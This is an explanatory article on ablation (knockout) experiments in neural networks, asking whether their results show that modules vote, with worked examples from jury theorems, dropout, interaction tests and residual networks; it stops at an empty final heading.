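# Knockout experiments as evidence for voting inside trained neural networks

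## What is a knockout experiment, and what would a vote inside a network be?

A knockout experiment, often called an ablation, is a way to find out what a part of a trained neural network does. A researcher disables the part, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much worse the network performs. The method comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage a region of the brain and record which abilities suffer. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, reason that the more important a neuron is, the more damage deleting it should do.

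In many networks, removing any one part does hardly any harm, and removing more parts does gradually more. Researchers have often concluded that the parts vote, each adding a little evidence for an answer, so that a few missing votes seldom change the outcome. The strength of that inference depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing part and on what makes a part count as a voter.

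### The parts of a network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Each of the 20 neurons in the first layer multiplies every number by a separate weight, adds up the products, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A second layer of 10 neurons does the same with the outputs of the first. The last layer computes ten scores, called logits, one for each digit, as weighted sums of the second layer's outputs. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training on 60,000 labelled images set the weights, and the network then classified 94.64% of 10,000 new images correctly.

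Suppose a network shown an image of a 7 gives a logit of 6.0 to "7" and 4.5 to "1", the next highest. The margin is the difference, 1.5. The network's answer stays right as long as "7" has the highest logit, so a knockout can remove most of the margin without changing the answer.

Larger networks have larger parts. A residual network is a sequence of blocks, each of which computes something from a running sum and adds the result back to it:

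$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

The running sum $x$ is the residual stream. Removing a whole layer of the digit classifier would cut the input off from the output, but removing a residual block only takes one term out of a sum. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have the same structure. Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from a block of ordinary neurons. An attention head moves information between positions in a text. It scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and passes on a weighted average of the information at those positions. Heads in one layer work in parallel, so a researcher can disable one while the others keep running, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this research, has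 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads and 12 neuron blocks. Here, "module" means any part that a researcher removes as one piece, from a single neuron to a chosen group of layers.

### The procedure

Meyes and colleagues chose one neuron in the first layer and set all its incoming weights to zero. Their network has no bias terms (constants that a neuron adds to its total), so this fixes the neuron's output at zero. They ran the 10,000 test images again and compared the accuracy with the original 94.64%. Removing neuron 6 lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Removing neuron 12 lowered it by 44.5 points, and the network lost most of its ability to recognise 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on 5s by 5.7 points.

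In every knockout, the experimenter chooses a module and a value to replace its output, runs the same inputs again, and compares the results. In a transformer, the experimenter must also choose whether to replace the output for all later modules or only one of them, and at every position in the text or only some. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tabulated the methods of seven well-known studies and found that no two agreed on all such choices.

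The comparison itself can use several measures. Accuracy is the easiest to understand and the least sensitive, since it registers nothing until some margin falls below zero. The margin shows damage that accuracy misses, but only with respect to one rival. The KL divergence takes in all the answers. If $p$ is the intact network's probability distribution and $q$ the distribution after the knockout, it is

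$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when nothing has changed. With two possible answers, a fall in the favoured one from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.23, while accuracy stays where it was. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, prefer this measure because it takes the intact network's own output as the standard. Measured against the correct labels, a network with parts missing can come out better than the whole on a narrow task, as the digit classifier did on 5s without neuron 3, and the mechanism removed would then look useless or harmful.

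"Ablation" also has another common meaning in machine learning. In a typical "ablation study", the designers of a system leave out one ingredient, train the reduced system from scratch, and report the difference. This tests whether a network can learn the task without the ingredient, while a knockout tests whether a particular trained network relies on it. The answers can differ because retraining lets the remaining parts take over. When Meyes and colleagues damaged VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, a single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80% of the filters in one layer gone. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, draw the contrast between the two tests for Mamba, a kind of layer that processes image patches in sequence. Earlier work had removed Mamba's central component, trained the network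 anew, and matched the original on image classification. Kousar and Zia wanted to know how much a finished network uses that component.

### What goes in place of the missing output

Knocking out a module means replacing its output with another value. Four kinds of replacement are common: zero, the module's average output, its output on a random input, and its output on an input that calls for a different answer. A module's output can be split into an average and a part that varies with the input, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the part that varies.

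A module's vote on input $x$ is the amount $m(x)$ that it adds to the margin of the right answer over its rival. If votes add up, the four replacements have the following effects.

| Replacement value | What becomes of the vote | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The module abstains, provided that zero is neutral | $m(x)$ |
| Average output | It casts its habitual vote | $m(x) - \bar m$ |
| Output on a random input $x'$ | It votes at random | $m(x) - m(x')$ |
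| Output on an opposite-answer input $x^*$ | It votes for the rival | $m(x) - m(x^*)$ |

Suppose a module adds 1 to the margin of "7" over "1" when the image shows a 7 and subtracts 1 when it shows a 1. The image above has a margin of 1.5. Replacing the module's output with zero lowers the margin by 1, so the network still answers "7". The average output over equal numbers of 7s and 1s is also zero, so it has the same effect. The output from a random image leaves the margin unchanged half of the time and lowers it by 2 the other half, which is enough to flip the answer. The output from an image of a 1 always lowers the margin by 2 and flips the answer. The average over 7s only equals the module's original output, so the knockout changes nothing. The same module on the same image can thus look dispensable or decisive depending on the replacement. Miller and colleagues point out that, in general,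 average and random-input values remove only what varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant.

Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Only deletion measures what a module contributed. They imagine a network with two inputs and two answers that depends entirely on one module. If the module's information were deleted, a sensible network would give each answer probability one half, for a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. If the module's value for the other input were inserted instead, the network would give the wrong answer probability one, and the divergence would be infinite.

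The table assumes that the rest of the network keeps working normally, which may not be true. Nothing in ordinary training makes zero a neutral value. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) relays researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. The head's output carries no information, but training fitted every later layer to a stream that includes the 100. If the output is set to zero, those layers receive inputs outside the range they were trained on, and their outputs may go wrong for reasons unrelated to a lost vote. For such a head, the better test is to replace the output with its average, which keeps the 100. In the paper's small transformer, replacing the first layer's heads with their averages raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

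Replacing a module's output with its average can give later layers a value that the module never produces on a real input, and they can respond to it in arbitrary ways. For example, a module that outputs +1 and −1 equally often has an average of zero. Li and Janson show that the average is the constant that minimizes squared error when everything downstream is linear, but neural networks are not linear. Using the module's real output from another input doesn't remove the problem either. The neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so exchanging one of them usually produces a combination that no input would.

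Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which searches for the replacement constant that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median module, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as random-input values. The best constant carries no information about the input, and no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. The extra damage from the other methods is therefore spoofing, which on these figures made up most of the damage from a typical knockout on this task. Li and Janson caution that a constant found by search may activate a mechanism that the intact network does not use for the task, and so make a module look less important than it is.

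Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the choice of replacement value usually changes the size of an effect more than the ranking of modules. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the average. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found its ranking of GPT-2 heads stable under zero, average, random-input and random-noise values. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an exception, from tests that removed the 1% of neurons most responsive to a grammatical rule. The damage from zero and the damage from the average correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of the seven models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the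 five models the average activity is almost exactly zero, so the two knockouts are nearly the same operation, and their agreement is weak evidence that the choice of value doesn't matter. In GPT-2 the average is often not close to zero.

The choice of replacement value matters far more when a researcher keeps a few modules and replaces all the others. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) identified the components behind individual predictions of a language model. Replacing those components with zero, average and random-input values changed the prediction in 81%, 74% and 75% of cases, respectively. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases. Zero does better in the second test because it also removes everything that was pushing against the answer, so its higher score is not further evidence for the chosen components.

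Kousar and Zia measured the effect of the disturbance directly. Replacing a block's output with its average shifts the residual stream. As a control, they applied a shift of the same size at the same place, but shuffled its components so that it bore no relation to what the block had computed. In MambaVision-T, an image classifier, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average over 50,000 images. The shuffled shift did practically the same harm, with the difference, averaged over blocks, between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, a plain transformer, the real knockout lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control. The small harm from removing a block may therefore reflect the loss of a small vote, as it partly does in DeiT-Small, or it may be what any shift of that size would do at that depth. Most knockout studies have no such control.

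### Four conditions for a vote

"Voting" can mean anything from a strict majority count to the mere fact that many parts contribute. To be testable it has to mean something narrower. A set of modules votes on an answer if the following hold:

1. Each member carries some evidence alone. From its contribution, without the others, one can predict the answer better than chance.
2. The network adds or counts the contributions. Each member computes its own separately, and they affect the answer only through the total.
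3. Members can partly stand in for one another. The network can lose some of them before answers change, and no particular one is indispensable.
4. Their errors are partly independent. The inputs on which one member favours the wrong answer are not all the same inputs on which the others do.

The fourth condition makes voting worthwhile. If 21 voters are each wrong 30% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time, but that rises to 30% if they all err on the same inputs, which makes twenty of them superfluous. Mathematicians have known this since Condorcet's work on juries in the eighteenth century. A network of identical copies would meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, so it would have spare parts rather than a vote.

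The second condition is easy to meet formally, because a transformer's logits can be written as a sum whatever the mechanism. Oskin writes the logit of a word as an exact sum over the transformer's components, apart from a share that comes straight from the input. Each term is a component's activity times the degree to which its output points toward that word. Because each term depends on what earlier components wrote into the stream, even a strict chain, in which every module needs the one before it, has a sum of contributions. The informative test is whether one member's contribution stays the same when another is removed. The terms can also be positive or negative, and they largely cancel. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that the total pushing away from the predicted word was a median of seven times the net amount in its favour.

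Adding scores also differs from taking a majority vote. Suppose three modules contribute +0.4, +0.3 and −2.0 to the margin of the right answer. The right answer wins a majority vote two to one, but loses when the scores are added, because they sum to −1.3. Knocking out the third module leaves the majority result unchanged but raises the sum to +0.7, so the right answer now wins by either rule. To take a majority vote, a network needs a step that makes every contribution the same size before adding, as in the early "committee machines", whose units could output only +1 or −1. The residual stream has no such step. If modules in a residual network or a transformer vote, they should be expected to add scores, so a single strong module can outweigh many weak ones.

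### Committees of networks and dropout

The idea began with separate networks. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) showed that combining several similar networks into a group, called an ensemble, reduces the errors that remain after tuning a single network as well as possible. The voters in an ensemble are easy to identify because each is a complete network with its own weights.

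Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), puts the committee inside a single network. It omits a random half of the neurons on every training example, so that no neuron can depend on particular others being present. A network with $N$ neurons that can be omitted contains $2^N$ "thinned" networks, one for each subset that can remain. After training, the "mean network" uses all the neurons, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate for the larger number. For one hidden layer with a softmax output, the mean network's output exactly equals an average over all the thinned networks.

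The proof is short. Let $h_i$ be the output of hidden neuron $i$, $w_{iy}$ its weight toward answer $y$, and $b_y$ a constant. The thinned network that keeps the subset $S$ gives answer $y$ the probability

$$p_S(y) = \frac{1}{Z_S}\exp\Big(b_y + \sum_{i \in S} h_i w_{iy}\Big),$$

where $Z_S$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The geometric mean of these probabilities is their product over all $2^N$ subsets, raised to the power $1/2^N$. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the geometric mean contains the average of the logits. Each neuron belongs to exactly half of the subsets, so that average is $b_y + \tfrac12\sum_i h_i w_{iy}$. The factors $Z_S$ are the same for every answer and disappear when one rescales the result to sum to one. What is left is the softmax of the network with halved weights.

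The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained. It applies to the second hidden layer of the digit classifier, whose ten neurons yield 1,024 thinned networks. Because that classifier has no bias terms, halving the last layer's weights halves every logit without changing their order, so the intact network always gives the same answer as the geometric mean of all 1,024. This would hold even if most of the thinned networks were useless. The identity satisfies only one of the four conditions, the adding of scores. Dropout adds training that rewards thinned networks for being right on their own.

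The identity also requires the $h_i$ to stay fixed when other neurons are removed. With dropout in two successive layers, a second-layer neuron's output changes depending on which first-layer neurons remain, and because that output is cut off at zero, its average differs from the output on the average input. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) measured how much this matters in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*. They trained 50 networks on each of seven two-way classification tasks. Each network had two hidden layers of ten neurons, small enough to run all $2^{20}$ (about a million) thinned versions. The error rate of the halved-weight network did not differ significantly from that of the exact geometric mean on any task. The arithmetic mean's error rates were within 0.75 percentage points of the geometric mean's.

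"Average of thinned networks" is therefore an accurate description of a dropout network's answers, but it is more doubtful that the thinned networks form a committee in Hansen and Salamon's sense. They share their weights, and training never samples the vast majority of them. To test the effect of sharing, Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 thinned networks separately on handwritten digits, each with its own weights and its own resampling of the data, and averaged their logits. This committee had an error rate of 1.66%, against 1.06% for the best single network trained with dropout. The comparison somewhat favors dropout, which averages over far more than 360 networks and for which the training settings had been chosen. Still, the result suggests that part of dropout's benefit comes from the shared weights rather than from averaging independently trained networks.

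Dropout also affects how to interpret a knockout. It repeatedly sets neurons to zero during training, so zeroing those same neurons in a knockout is close to an abstention. But as Li and Janson note, dropout also encourages the network to spread each computation over many neurons, so a later knockout will reveal redundancy that the training method created. The 2016 claim that residual networks are ensembles extended the ensemble idea from thinned networks to the many paths through a stack of blocks.

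## What damage would a vote predict, and what else predicts the same?

Suppose that eleven modules vote on a question with two possible answers. Each module is right on 70% of inputs, their errors are independent, and the network gives the answer with more votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the relevant result, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. A knockout experiment removes voters, so the same arithmetic gives the expected damage.

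### How a majority loses accuracy

If each of $k$ voters is right with probability $p$, the chance that exactly $j$ of them are right is $\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$, where $\binom{k}{j}$ counts the ways of choosing $j$ voters out of $k$. For odd $k$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

If three independent voters are each right on 70% of inputs, all three are right on 34.3% of inputs and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. The same calculation gives 83.7% for five voters, 87.4% for seven, 90.1% for nine and 92.2% for eleven.

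Removing one of the eleven voters lowers accuracy by only 2.1 points, because one vote can change the outcome only when the result is close. On 79% of inputs at least seven voters are right, so removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome. On 13.2% of inputs the right answer wins six to five, and on 5.7% it loses five to six. In both cases the removed voter is on the winning side with probability 6/11, and removing it leaves a tie, which a coin toss settles. The net loss is (13.2 − 5.7) × 6/11 × 1/2, or 2.1 points.

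Removing a second voter costs nothing. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, proves that ten voters with fair tie-breaking are exactly as accurate as nine. If a random voter leaves a group of ten, any real majority survives, and a tie goes either way with equal probability, just as the coin toss would have decided it. The curve therefore falls in steps of two voters. For the size of each step, Liu gives the formula

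$$P_{2n+3} - P_{2n+1} = \binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{n+1}\,(2p-1).$$

If each voter is right 70% of the time, going from eleven voters to nine lowers the group's accuracy by 2.1 points. Removing two more at a time until one is left lowers it by another 2.7, 3.7, 5.3 and 8.4 points. The losses grow because close votes become more common as the group shrinks: eleven voters split six to five on 19% of inputs, while three voters split two to one on 63%. The early losses are easy to miss, since 2.1 points is about four answers on a test of 200 inputs.

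The calculation assumes that every input is equally hard. Liu also considers inputs that vary in difficulty. Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time on 70% of the inputs, but only 40% of the time on the rest. On the hard inputs, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and accuracy over all inputs peaks at five voters. A majority vote of five is right 78.9% of the time and a vote of eleven only 77.4%, so removing six of the eleven voters would raise accuracy. A knockout that leaves accuracy unchanged, or even improves it, is therefore compatible with voting.

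With more than two possible answers, as in digit recognition, a vote's accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread among the wrong answers. Suppose three voters are each right 40% of the time on a question with three possible answers. By Liu's formulas, their vote is right 42.4% of the time if their errors divide evenly between the two wrong answers, but only 35.2% if every error falls on the same one. Voting can therefore improve accuracy even when each voter is wrong more often than right.

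### Chains, backups and identical voters

Three other mechanisms are simple enough to give exact curves. A chain needs every module, so removing any one reduces a two-answer network to chance. With backups, any one copy can do the whole job, so accuracy stays the same until the last copy is removed. Voters that all make the same errors are right 70% of the time however many remain. The table compares them, with the chain and the backups starting at the same accuracy as the independent voters.

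| Modules left | Independent voters | Chain | Backups | Identical voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 70% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 50% | 92.2% | 70% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 50% | 92.2% | 70% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 50% | 92.2% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 50% | 92.2% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 50% | 92.2% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 92.2% | 70% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

One harmless removal is enough to rule out the chain. The other columns are harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because its independent voters are weak. If each were right 99% of the time, all eleven would agree on the right answer for 90% of inputs, and removing ten would lower accuracy by about one percentage point. If the network counts only the votes of those that remain, any ten can be removed on an input where all eleven agree without changing the answer, just as if they were backups.

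Philosophers face the same difficulty in defining causation. Chockler and Halpern (2003), in *Responsibility and blame*, compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. In the 6–5 election, the result would have changed without any one of the six winning votes. No single vote mattered in this way in the 11–0 election, so no vote counts as a cause under a simple "but for" test. Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other votes would first have to change before a given vote became decisive. In the 11–0 election the number is five, and they assign each voter a degree of responsibility of 1/(5+1), or one sixth. In the 6–5 election the number is zero, so each winning voter's responsibility is one.

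Their calculation has voters switch sides, while a knockout with a neutral replacement value makes them abstain. Making modules switch sides can distinguish unanimous voters from backups. Suppose an experimenter takes eleven modules and, one at a time, replaces each module's output with its output on an opposite-answer input. The answer changes at the sixth replacement if the modules are unanimous voters, but only at the eleventh if they are backups and any one of them is enough. Abstention can have a similar effect to switching sides if the network needs six votes for an answer regardless of how many modules are present, because eleven unanimous voters can then lose five members but not six.

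### How shared errors shrink a jury

Identical voters are an extreme case, but the binomial calculation is also wrong when voters' errors only partly overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who vote in secret and never influence one another still tend to err together if they have seen the same misleading evidence.

A standard formula from survey statistics turns the overlap into an effective number of voters. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, then $k$ voters are worth

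$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to a panel of nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation that kept each judge's own error pattern but made the errors independent, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one.

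A knockout experiment would make this panel look very robust. Removing four of the nine judges would lose only 0.22 of an effective vote, because the remaining five are worth 1.96 votes on average. The loss is small because most members add almost nothing, but measuring the damage alone would not reveal that. Agreement among the members is weak evidence too. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51 independent ones, and a unanimous verdict carried no more evidence than that. Neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained their shared errors.

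These judges were separate models. Modules in one network have more in common, since they learn from the same data and often read the same input. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) shows how much can depend on this. If $H$ attention heads in a layer are redundant and each fails independently with probability $p$, the layer fails with probability $p^H$. If the heads are specialised and the layer needs all of them, its failure probability can be as high as $Hp$. For twelve heads that each fail 1% of the time, these probabilities are one in $10^{24}$ and up to 12%. But the paper calls the independence assumption suspect, because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and the same noise affects them all. Joint training may instead lead modules to fail on different inputs, because it rewards a module for being right where the others are wrong. A researcher therefore has to measure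 the correlation, which requires each module's own answer on each input. Removing modules does not by itself supply those answers.

Even the average correlation between voters does not determine the damage curve. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), reviewing the political scientist Krishna Ladha's work on correlated votes, notes that the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies. For example, consider two groups of eleven voters, where each voter is right 70% of the time and the correlation between voters is 0.43. In the first group, all eleven copy a single voter on a randomly chosen three-sevenths of inputs and err independently on the rest, and the majority is right on 82.7% of inputs. In the second, everyone is right on the easy half of the inputs and each voter is independently right 40% of the time on the other half, and the majority is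 right on only 62.3%. Removing voters would lower the majority's accuracy in the first group but raise it in the second.

### How accuracy disguises a sum

A residual network or a transformer is more likely to add its modules' scores than to count their votes. Suppose five modules contribute 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to the logit of the right answer, and a rival answer has a logit of 1.5 from other parts of the network. The right answer's logit is 3.0, so it wins by a margin of 1.5. Removing any one module lowers the margin, to 0.5 for the largest contribution and 1.3 for the smallest, but doesn't change the answer. Removing the two largest lowers the margin to −0.3 and the rival wins, so those two modules are a blocking set.

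The two measures give differently shaped curves when the experimenter removes modules in every possible combination.

| Modules removed | Average margin | Combinations that leave the answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0 of 1 |

The average margin falls by 0.6 with each removal, because each module adds the same amount whatever the others do. Accuracy stays perfect after one removal, drops a little after two, and collapses after three. A researcher who saw only the accuracy figures might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the modules back one another up until too many are gone.

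Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that accuracy can hide contributors that do not cross a threshold alone, and can also make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters because it happens to cross the threshold. In the example, once the module contributing 0.8 is gone, removing the one contributing 0.6 leaves a margin of 0.1 and the answer stays the same, while removing the one contributing 1.0 flips it. The 0.6 module appears useless and the 1.0 module decisive, although their contributions differ by less than a factor of two.

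Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the margin for exploratory work because most effects on it add together. The effects don't add exactly, because a transformer rescales the residual stream according to its overall size before computing the logits, so removing one contribution slightly changes the weight of the others. Small departures from additivity therefore need not mean much.

### Testing for interaction

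To check whether two modules simply add, a researcher removes each alone and then both together. If $D(A)$ is the damage from removing module $A$, the interaction between $A$ and $B$ is

$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

Geneticists use the same quantity to test whether the effect of one mutation depends on another. *The context-dependence of mutations* (2015) writes it as $(y_{11}-y_{10})-(y_{01}-y_{00})$, where the subscripts record the state of each of two sites. When $y$ measures damage, the interaction is zero for modules that add. It is positive for a pair of backups, because removing either one alone does nothing and removing both does all the damage. It is negative for a chain, because the first removal already breaks the chain and the second adds no further damage. These signs reverse when $y$ measures performance.

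The result depends on the measure of damage. These are the values for the two largest modules in the example, treating the rival as the only other answer:

| Measure of damage | Remove 1.0 | Remove 0.8 | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin lost | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Probability lost | 0.195 | 0.149 | 0.392 | +0.05 |
| KL divergence | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.325 | +0.18 |

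When damage is measured by accuracy, two modules that merely add can look like perfect backups or like a chain, depending on the margin. If the rival has a logit of 2.5, the margin is only 0.5, and removing either module changes the answer. The accuracy loss is then 1 whether one module is removed or both, so the interaction is −1. Over a large test set, inputs with wide margins push the interaction up and inputs with narrow margins push it down, so its value depends as much on how close the decisions are as on how the modules work together.

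The problem with the KL divergence is less obvious because it is continuous and registers small changes. Near the intact network's output, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Doubling a small change therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, so removing two equal contributions that simply add does about twice as much damage as the sum of the damages from removing each alone. In the example, the ratio is 2.2.

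Psychology and genetics have the same problem. *Discourse on measurement* (2025) gives an example in which two influences add up in the strength of a memory but can appear to interact when a psychologist measures the probability of recall. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and inherited predispositions across 32 human traits. About 46% of them lost significance under some simple rescaling of the trait. One for height disappeared when the researchers took logarithms, which suggests that the genetic effects multiply. An interaction survives every order-preserving rescaling if the direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor. In a network, this would mean that removing a module hurts performance when its partner is present but improves it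 when the partner is gone.

Some interactions are not just effects of scale. Sailer and Harms, in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (2017), found nonlinear scales in five of seven genetic data sets, but interactions remained in all seven after they corrected for this. Networks contain real interactions too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help write the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Removing all three changes the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Since the measure is the margin, a threshold can't explain the excess. In the example above, a plain sum measured by KL divergence produced an even larger ratio, so the ratio means little unless the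 scale is known.

Researchers also disagree about whether a positive or a negative interaction indicates redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that removing a whole community of attention heads damaged a model's ability to continue repeated sequences far more than the sum of the separate removals, and took this as evidence of redundancy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which removed attention heads and selected neurons from medical language models, took a negative interaction as evidence of redundancy instead. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect fell 24% short of the sum, and the paper inferred that the two groups overlap. That fits if "overlap" means that both removals damage the same pathway, but a chain would produce the same shortfall. If redundancy means that either part can do the job without the other, the interaction should be positive. The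 paper notes that its result is a single, unreplicated measurement.

A pairwise test can also miss backups. With three or more perfect backups, removing any two does no damage, so every pairwise interaction is zero, as it would be for a sum. Removing any one also does no damage, so each backup looks irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measurements of individual modules in the intact network cannot in general distinguish a dormant backup from a part with no role. It proposes removing the suspected main modules first, then checking whether removing a candidate does more damage than it did in the intact network. The increase combines the interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed set, so the researcher needn't test each combination separately.

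A single interaction score can also average to zero when two modules substitute for each other on some inputs and depend on each other on others. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scores the two effects separately for all 45 pairs among ten GPT-2 heads, using the margin on the same name-completion task. Heads that detect a repeated word and heads that continue earlier patterns were substitutes, with a redundancy score of 0.226 and a cooperation score of zero. The pattern-continuing heads cooperated with the heads that suppress the repeated name, scoring 0.383 for cooperation and 0.003 for redundancy. Three of the ten heads had almost no effect when removed alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

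Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small for chains, backups and sums, which they called AND, OR and ADDER gates. They sorted connections between modules by two tests. One inserted values from an altered sentence into a normal run, and the other inserted normal values into a run on the altered sentence. They classed connections that mattered only in the first test as AND, only in the second as OR, and in both as ADDER. They then removed one or two connections into the same module, 30 times for each receiving module, and measured the damage as KL divergence. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and significantly more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one connection did little damage.

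The OR result follows partly from the labelling, because a connection that did much damage when removed alone would not have been labelled OR. The AND result is more informative, since the connections were sorted without removing two at once. The ADDER result shows that damage accumulates, but on this scale it can't establish that the contributions simply add. The experiments also don't settle how much of GPT-2 works by addition, because one search method found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of connection, while another found many more ADDERs.

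*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) proposes that the first-layer heads of a small transformer form a "voting ensemble" on one task, because their outputs align strongly with the direction that decides the answer. This alignment supports the claim that the heads add evidence directly to the decision. It doesn't show whether their errors are independent, because eleven identical heads would align just as well.

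The table below lists the damage each mechanism predicts. Damage is measured on the margin unless a cell names accuracy, and a dagger marks an observation that would distinguish that mechanism from a vote. Many knockout studies report only the first two columns. If those results measure only accuracy, they rule out a chain but little else. A gradual loss of margin is not specific to votes either, because a code spread over many units can also degrade smoothly.

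| Mechanism | One removal | Many removals | One member alone | Interaction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote by adding scores | Small loss | Steady loss | Part of the margin, accuracy above chance | About zero | Partly independent |
| Chain | Total loss† | No further loss† | Chance† | Negative† | No separate answers to compare |
| Backups | Little or no loss | Little loss until the last copy goes† | Nearly the full margin† | Positive, but only once the last copy goes† | Shared or independent |
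| Identical voters | Small loss, accuracy unchanged | Steady loss, accuracy unchanged until the last goes | Part of the margin, same accuracy as the whole† | About zero | The same† |

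## Do residual networks behave like ensembles?

The best-known evidence for voting inside a single network comes from residual networks. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from trained image classifiers and found that most deletions did almost no harm. They concluded that the many routes through the network act like the members of an ensemble.

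### One stack, many paths

With input $y_0$ and three blocks $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the output of a residual network is

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

At every block, a signal can pass through $f_i$ or skip it, so three blocks give eight paths from input to output. One skips every block, three pass through a single block, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$.

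Each path through block 2 has a counterpart that skips block 2 but is otherwise the same, so deleting $f_2$ removes four of the eight paths. In general, deleting a block from a residual network removes half of its paths, whereas deleting a layer from a network without skip connections removes the only path.

### The deletion and shuffling tests

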